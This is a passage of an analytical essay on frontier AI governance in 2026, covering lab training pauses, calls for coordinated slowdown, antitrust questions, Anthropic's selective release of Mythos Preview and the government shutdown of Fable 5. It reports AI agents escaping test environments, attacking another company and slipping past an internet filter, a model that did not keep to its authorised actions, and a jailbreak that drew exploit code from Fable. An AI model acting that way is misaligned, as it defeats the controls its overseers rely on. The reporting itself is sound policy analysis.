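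OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks and covered models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had also paused some work on its next model, Astra.

Anthropic held back some work too. It said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

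OpenAI paused training again in September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carried a headline about this second pause, which came after agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a filter on its internet access during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever software tools were involved.

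OpenAI lost time to these pauses while its rivals were close behind. In the basic race model, a leader in that position would have cut its safety further. The model with personal risk fits better, because OpenAI had to answer for what its agents had done and could expect more trouble if it happened again. But two weeks is short compared with a training run, which can last more than 100 days, and competitive pressure may have kept the pause from lasting longer.

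*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed a more ambitious scheme years earlier. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work after problems with their own models, but each decided alone when to start again, and their rivals had no duty to stop with them.

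### Staff and executives ask for help

Many people at the labs wanted something closer to that scheme. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Two days later, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

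The headline refers to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both do better if neither betrayed the other, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. The signatories made a similar argument about AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises it as a claim that no company or country can slow things down alone.

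The letter's signatories asked for tools but did not commit anyone to using them. Zvi supported the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but noted that the signatories had not called for any change of pace at the time. The letter is therefore better evidence of lab employees' fears than of restraint. It is still important evidence, because these employees knew more than outsiders about how fast the work was moving, and some of them had the authority to slow it down.

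On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that safety research could not keep up. He cited the Hugging Face incident as proof that existing safeguards weren't good enough. He proposed slowing development without halting it, in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace across the industry, and working with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

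For the first time, four rivals agreed on the need to slow down, but only in principle. Anthropic committed only to the first step, inviting evaluators in, which doesn't require a lab to train its models more slowly.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Amodei's second step could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown might count as one. A customer who proves a loss from such an agreement can collect three times that loss.

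On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, mostly through the public statements of 12 September. They say the slowdown would give customers less for their money. They object to companies taking the "shortcut" of slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

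A 1978 Supreme Court case supports part of their argument. Members of a society of engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and the society said that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The Court ruled against the society, holding that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad for safety.

But the subscribers first have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives who publicly praise a rival's essay have not obviously made one. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) notes that the claims have not been proven in court. The subscribers would also have to show that a deal slowed the improvement of the companies' models, but OpenAI's first pause began before the essay appeared.

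Sharing knowledge about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI safety, but says the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that they didn't need a waiver to talk.

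Amodei had asked the government for exactly that, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had made a bigger request, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The waiver would let labs share information about a dangerous behaviour, while the exemption might let the leading companies decide how quickly anyone improves.

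Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was suspicious of companies that asked for regulations and an exemption at the same time. He said this could protect them from new competitors and called it "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed by the leading companies would help them keep their lead. But it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can fear an accident and also welcome having fewer competitors.

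Some former enforcers who are usually hard on large technology companies thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said competition law doesn't forbid genuine work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. A company can also ask the department in advance whether it would object to a plan. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

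These routes would probably cover most safety research, but an agreement to train more slowly is much harder to fit into them. Holland & Knight find that existing legal protections, such as a law that encourages joint research, only partly cover such agreements. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still left open whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that even the Accord could create antitrust problems, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

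Competition law is a real obstacle to a private agreement on pace, but a poor excuse for doing nothing. Each lab can legally slow down on its own, share what it learns about safety and ask the government for rules that bind everyone. The subscribers who sued do not object to labs asking for such rules. If Congress required every lab to meet the same safety conditions before a large training run, the labs could slow down together by obeying the law, without an agreement among themselves.

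### Were the pauses self-regulation?

No law required OpenAI's pauses, but their timing suggests that the accidents mattered more than any earlier promise. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents had attacked another company, and stopped again when an agent got past its restrictions. If the first escape had done no damage outside the company, or if nobody had noticed it, OpenAI might well have continued training.

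OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra is the best evidence for self-regulation. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The company was responding to what its model might be able to do, as a safety framework is meant to ensure. But it acted less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody can tell how strictly it would have interpreted its framework without that attack.

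Companies might also have held back because they expected a law, as they had reason to in June. Early that month, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation, and two members of Congress from different parties had a draft bill, as Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The government had also shown it could interrupt a product. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. On 4 August, officials met the big labs at the White House to discuss how the government would handle frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and a company that wanted a say in the rules would have wanted to look responsible that month.

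The threat of a federal law explains the September pause less well. By then Trump was dismissing warnings about AI and resisting new safety rules, yet OpenAI announced a wider pause than it had in August. State laws, lawsuits and nervous customers could still have influenced the company, but the simplest explanation is that its agents had escaped again. Some of its managers may also have been frightened by what they saw.

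Restraint that depends on accidents begins only after something has gone wrong. That may be enough when the accident is an intrusion that engineers can stop and investigate. It would not help if the first serious accident were irreversible. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's original policy were meant to make companies stop before such an accident, but the Seoul commitments let each company set its own limit, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

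The pauses do disprove the strongest form of the companies' argument, that no lab can slow down unless the others do. OpenAI stopped important work twice in two months and remained one of the leaders, so a lab can evidently stay competitive after a short delay. Nobody knows whether it could after a six-month delay, and no lab has volunteered to try one.

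## Is a company that withholds a model governing?

When OpenAI paused its training in August and September 2026, the pause mainly hurt OpenAI. A company that holds back a finished model can affect people who have never dealt with the company, especially if it lets some organisations use the model and turns others away. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Even Anthropic's critics mostly accept that it was right not to put the model on general sale, but they disagree with its defenders about whether it was simply choosing its customers or had begun to govern.

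### What Mythos Preview could do

Software has many mistakes, and some let an intruder crash a machine or take it over. A flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. An attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Until recently, only a few experts could find serious flaws in well-tested software and write exploits for them.

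Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

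Earlier models could find flaws, but Mythos Preview could also build exploits from them and link those into a complete attack. This combination worried the company's security researchers most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls it one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

British government testers found a real advance, though more limited than the headlines suggested. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports some improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

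### Who got the model

The same skill helps defenders, because they can fix a flaw if they find it first. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that run important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

Eleven launch partners joined: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

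In its announcement, Anthropic described those other organisations only as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, but Anthropic published no fuller criteria and no way to appeal against a refusal.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this, as Anthropic says in a footnote to the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. So a close reader of the policy could not have predicted that Anthropic would withhold the model.

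### Which governments knew, and when

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend their computers. Anthropic briefed CISA on the model, but two weeks after the launch the agency still couldn't use it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was already using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the military use of its models.

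Anthropic may not be to blame for CISA's wait, because the agency had lost more than a third of its staff and the turmoil there may have slowed its attempts to get access. Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026) dates CISA's access to about 10 June. Other officials learned about the model in briefings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports a briefing for congressional staff, and Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports two for the officials who run federal agencies' computer systems.

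| Public body | What it got | When |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | Use of the model | By 21 April |
| US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | A chance to test it, reportedly | By 21 April |
| UK AI Security Institute | A chance to test it | April |
| Staff of a House committee | A classified briefing | 23 April |
| Chief information officers of US agencies | Briefings | 7 and 8 May |
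| CISA | A briefing, then full access | Briefing in April or earlier, access about 10 June |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A later version, Mythos 5 | Confirmed in September |

The European Commission at first welcomed the decision to withhold the model, as IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reported. It then spent months seeking access for its own agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered access in late May after EU lobbying, but the two sides negotiated its type and scope all summer, and American export restrictions complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that ENISA still didn't get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get it either, though it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

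The American government also influenced which companies could join. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House was concerned about security and, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, about Anthropic having less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

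### A leak and a public version

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said they weren't using it for cybersecurity, and carried Anthropic's statement that it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. If Bloomberg's source was right about how they used it, the public was lucky, because everyone with an unpatched computer was depending on Anthropic and its suppliers to keep the model secure.

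On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. If a user asks about a risky subject in hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes these safeguards and the anger over another safeguard that was meant to be invisible.

Under the hidden safeguard, people building frontier language models would have got worse help without knowing it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not want to speed up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers protested, it agreed within days to tell users when it restricted their requests. Fable had been available for three days when a government order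 led Anthropic to take it offline for almost three weeks.

On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join, and Anthropic said it would move the Glasswing members into it.

### How OpenAI has held models back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published their own copy.

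GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Zvi still thinks, in *Claude Mythos*, that the caution about releasing it was reasonable, because nobody knew what cheap machine-written text would do. He says the danger from Mythos Preview, by contrast, was specific, since anyone with a credit card could have obtained ways into most of the world's software had it been released.

OpenAI was more selective with its later hacking models. In April 2026 it gave different groups different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking ability under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, as Axios reported in September.

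OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under a written rule, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without one. OpenAI wrote the rule itself and decides when a model has met it, but outsiders can at least read the rule and ask whether the company followed it.

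### Was it marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* raised this suspicion and pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, had worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Stratechery's essay also treats the suspicion as understandable, since Anthropic was selling a version of the model two months after calling it too dangerous to release.

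The technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account. The British testers, who had no product to sell, found a large improvement. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed the flaws that Anthropic had described, which indicates that those flaws were real. But the British tests didn't check the claim about thousands of zero-days, and most of those were still secret in April because they hadn't been fixed. Stratechery's essay also accepts that the cautious launch may well have been justified.

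Anthropic's motive is harder to settle. It could have been both frightened of its model and pleased with the publicity. A shortage of computing power would have given it another reason to limit the number of users, although it denies having a shortage. The essay argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons but that they keep suiting its business. For example, the company began keeping data from all use of Fable for 30 days, even for business customers who had been promised that their data wouldn't be kept. It said it needed the data to stop people getting around the safeguards and wouldn't train on it, but such data would be very valuable for improving later models.

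The hidden restriction on Fable is better evidence of self-interest than the Mythos launch, because it would have weakened help specifically for people building competing models. The marketing theory explains it poorly, since a company gains no publicity from a safeguard customers can't see.

Even if a company proved that its motives were good, it could still be making decisions that somebody else ought to make.

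### The case that this is government

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos relieved the public but did not protect it, since no regulator could have demanded that choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* calls the choice responsible but warns that little would compel the next developer to do the same. Both call for independent checks before release.

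Critics can also object that Glasswing gave some organisations, but not others, months to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic therefore influenced who would be safer and who would carry more of the risk. The people affected didn't elect the company, had no part in setting its criteria and couldn't appeal. A public authority that distributed a scarce vaccine this way would face questions in parliament and probably in court.

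Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on how seriously the decision affects outsiders, who authorised it, whether anyone can contest it, and whether the people affected can go elsewhere.

### How much does it affect outsiders?

Companies often refuse to sell things, and the law generally lets them choose their customers, with exceptions for discrimination and some conduct by monopolists. A hospital in Leeds would have been no less secure than before if Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away, but it would have been in much greater danger if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, which Zvi expected to cause "chaos". That danger is a good reason to refuse general release, but it does not show that Anthropic should have chosen who got the model instead.

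The effect on outsiders depends on what the chosen organisations do. When Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including companies that Anthropic turned away. When JPMorganChase scans its own network, its customers become safer, but a small bank's customers do not. They may become less safe if attackers who can no longer get into JPMorganChase try the small bank instead.

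Axios' sources said in April that organisations with access were mostly using the model to search their own networks. This weakens the claim that Glasswing was simply protecting everyone's software, although a safer Microsoft or Amazon also helps many customers. A list made up entirely of people who maintain shared software would be easier to defend, because the benefits would spread well beyond those on it.

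Anthropic did not bind outsiders as a law does, because it couldn't order the small bank to do anything or punish it for disobeying. It could still affect the bank seriously, just as a government can affect towns when it decides which ones get flood defences.

### Who authorised it?

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to keep its own model private, but it is harder to say who gave it the right to decide which public services should get help first.

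Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes control over a technology from authority, which is control that is morally acceptable because the people it affects consent to it. Consent can come from taking part in the decision, for instance through democratic procedures, or from results that meet the public's needs. Roberts finds that the biggest technology companies, which he calls "quasi-sovereigns", have a great deal of control over AI but little legitimacy from participation and questionable legitimacy from results.

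His example from the pandemic closely parallels Glasswing. In 2020 Apple and Google offered governments a way to make contact-tracing apps work on nearly every phone, but designed it so that health authorities could not build central databases of infections. Britain and Germany eventually accepted those terms, while France found them too restrictive and built its own system. The companies' design may well have been better for privacy, but it left governments with less choice about their own health policies, and voters who disliked it could not remove Apple's board.

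On Roberts's account, Anthropic can claim some legitimacy if Glasswing made people safer. But outsiders would need to see the results, and Anthropic had good reasons to keep many of them secret. For flaws that nobody had fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known without revealing the details to attackers. It also promised a public report within 90 days, but until people can see the results, they have to take the company's word for them.

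Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as an observable, widespread belief among the people subject to a power that it is being exercised rightfully. He argues that a system can work well and still lack legitimacy, as social media did when platforms let far more people publish and organise but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. By that test, even if Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners perfectly, people could still have objected to Anthropic making the choice.

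Security research offers a better precedent for Anthropic than the vaccine example. A researcher who finds a serious software flaw usually tells the software's maker first and gives it time to prepare a fix before telling everyone else. No legislature has to approve this, and few people would say the researcher is governing. Anthropic followed the same custom with the flaws Mythos Preview found.

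The custom works because the flaw determines who should hear about it. A bug in FFmpeg, for example, goes to the people who maintain FFmpeg. But Anthropic was also giving partners the tool that finds bugs, and nothing about that tool determines whether a bank or a hospital should have it first. The custom is therefore a much better precedent for how Anthropic handled the bugs it found than for how it chose its partners.

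### Can anyone contest it?

Some outsiders did influence the list. The White House objected to its expansion, and the EU lobbied until ENISA was added. Critics who say nobody could challenge Anthropic therefore overstate their case.

But those challenges depended on power, which a small hospital has little of. Under Abiri's principle of contestation, people affected by a rule should have an accessible way to challenge it, an impartial review and a remedy if they win. Private lobbying by governments gives no one else any of these. The White House's lobbying may have made matters worse, because two bodies could have refused a company that wanted access after April, and neither had published its criteria.

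Applying for one of the new levels of access is fairer than waiting for an invitation, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The company had suggested in April that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for the work. Abiri would probably call that an improvement in procedure. He credits Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews decisions about posts, with making the company's choices less arbitrary. But he thinks such a panel can't justify Meta holding that power in the first place, so he wants public institutions to take part in making the rules.

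The hidden restriction on Fable was the hardest of Anthropic's decisions to contest, because a researcher who got deliberately poor answers would not have known that they were deliberate. Companies that were refused access to Glasswing at least knew about the refusal.

### Can the people affected go elsewhere?

If competitors soon have equally capable models, an organisation that one company rejects can try another. OpenAI already had GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. It was also quicker to engage with the EU. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI's representative George Osborne, a former British finance minister, wrote to the Commission offering access. Anthropic had recently declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

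Openly published models follow more slowly. The Stimson Center's article cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that they trail the best closed models by six to nine months, and infers that an open model would match Mythos's abilities within a year. It accepts that temporarily restricting the first model of this kind may have been right, but argues that governments should put more effort into fixing software and less into controlling access. Outsiders matched GPT-2 in six months, which supports the expectation of quick copying, though copying a frontier model now costs vastly more.

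Anthropic therefore probably controls access to any one level of ability only briefly. But a few months matter a great deal when defenders are trying to fix flaws before attackers find them, and CISA did not have the model for the first two. A leading company also regains this power each time it builds a better model. ENISA had only just begun testing Mythos 5 when the Commission confirmed that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1.

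Going elsewhere also helps less if every leading lab selects its users. A small hospital that Anthropic refuses may find that OpenAI gives priority to the same users as Anthropic. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the hospital can use it, but attackers can too.

### When a company keeps a model from everyone

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much easier to justify than the Glasswing list. It didn't give one bank a head start over another, and customers who wanted the model could still use GPT-6 Astra or a competitor's product. The decision was close to an ordinary manufacturer's decision not to ship a machine that doesn't respond to its controls, and OpenAI didn't need a public mandate to make it.

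Refusal would be harder to defend if a model could do enormous good and no alternative existed. Suppose one company had the only model that could design a vaccine during an epidemic and refused to sell it. Outsiders would have a strong claim to a say in that decision, even though the company had done nothing else. Mythos Preview was partly such a case, since the hospitals that most needed help finding flaws could not simply buy it.

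Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but its own staff had already been using a version of it for six weeks when the company announced it. They started after only a 24-hour internal review. Customers and rivals noticed Anthropic's decision not to sell the model, but the company had earlier decided on its own to start using it.

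## Can a government overrule an AI company?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five hours nobody could use either. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order is the clearest test so far of whether a state can overrule an AI lab. The government prevailed, though it has never fully explained why it issued the order.

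### A voluntary system, ten days old

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the developer could choose together with officials.

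Trump ruled out using that part of the order to require a licence or advance approval for a new model. This limit applied only to officials' powers under the order, and the Commerce Department kept the powers over exports that Congress had already given it.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, it also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

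Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

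Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic on 12 June to withdraw the model and that the company didn't do so until the order arrived. They disagree about most of the rest. Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and unnamed sources. The government's version comes from unnamed officials, some of them quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and from a public post by David Sacks, a Trump adviser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

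| Point in dispute | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | It told officials about the release several times, and they explicitly approved it | Anthropic knew that someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway |
| Warning | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat | Officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade it |
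| Chance to fix the problem | Officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak | Officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused |
| Seriousness | The flaws were minor, and other public models could find them | The jailbreak could let people use Fable as a cyber weapon |

The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. He didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

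The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. It covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Many customers also reach the model through other companies' software, where one automated tool may pass on requests from hundreds of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to control such indirect access too. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m.

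### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it would obey but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

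Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but its finding had some outside support. It had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask.

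Officials could still reasonably worry that if Amazon's staff could get past the safeguards for something minor within days, somebody else might soon get past them for something serious. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials saw it this way. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately left a margin by blocking many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak could succeed on one of those without getting near the dangerous ones. Which side was right depends on how hard the next jailbreak would have been, and the government published no assessment of that.

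Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Amazon called. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. That would help explain why a modest jailbreak provoked such a drastic response.

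### Was using Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence. The bureau doesn't have to consult the public first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both legal grounds for Lutnick's order. He cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, and he named no military use. He also cited a law on temporary controls for emerging technology, but that law supports the order only if letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it.

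Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Giving such a person a model's weights would probably count too. But Fable's users receive only answers, not the weights, and the export bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

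One of the government's two possible replies is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

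The other reply is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to make hacking tools. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this reply more seriously, but points out that it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

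Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. The Commerce Department could therefore use the same legal theory again. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, although a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

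A right to sue would not have helped Anthropic much in June. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, and its competitors were still selling their best models. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the share sale. A company in that position will usually negotiate, even if it expects to win in court a year later.

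### How the models came back

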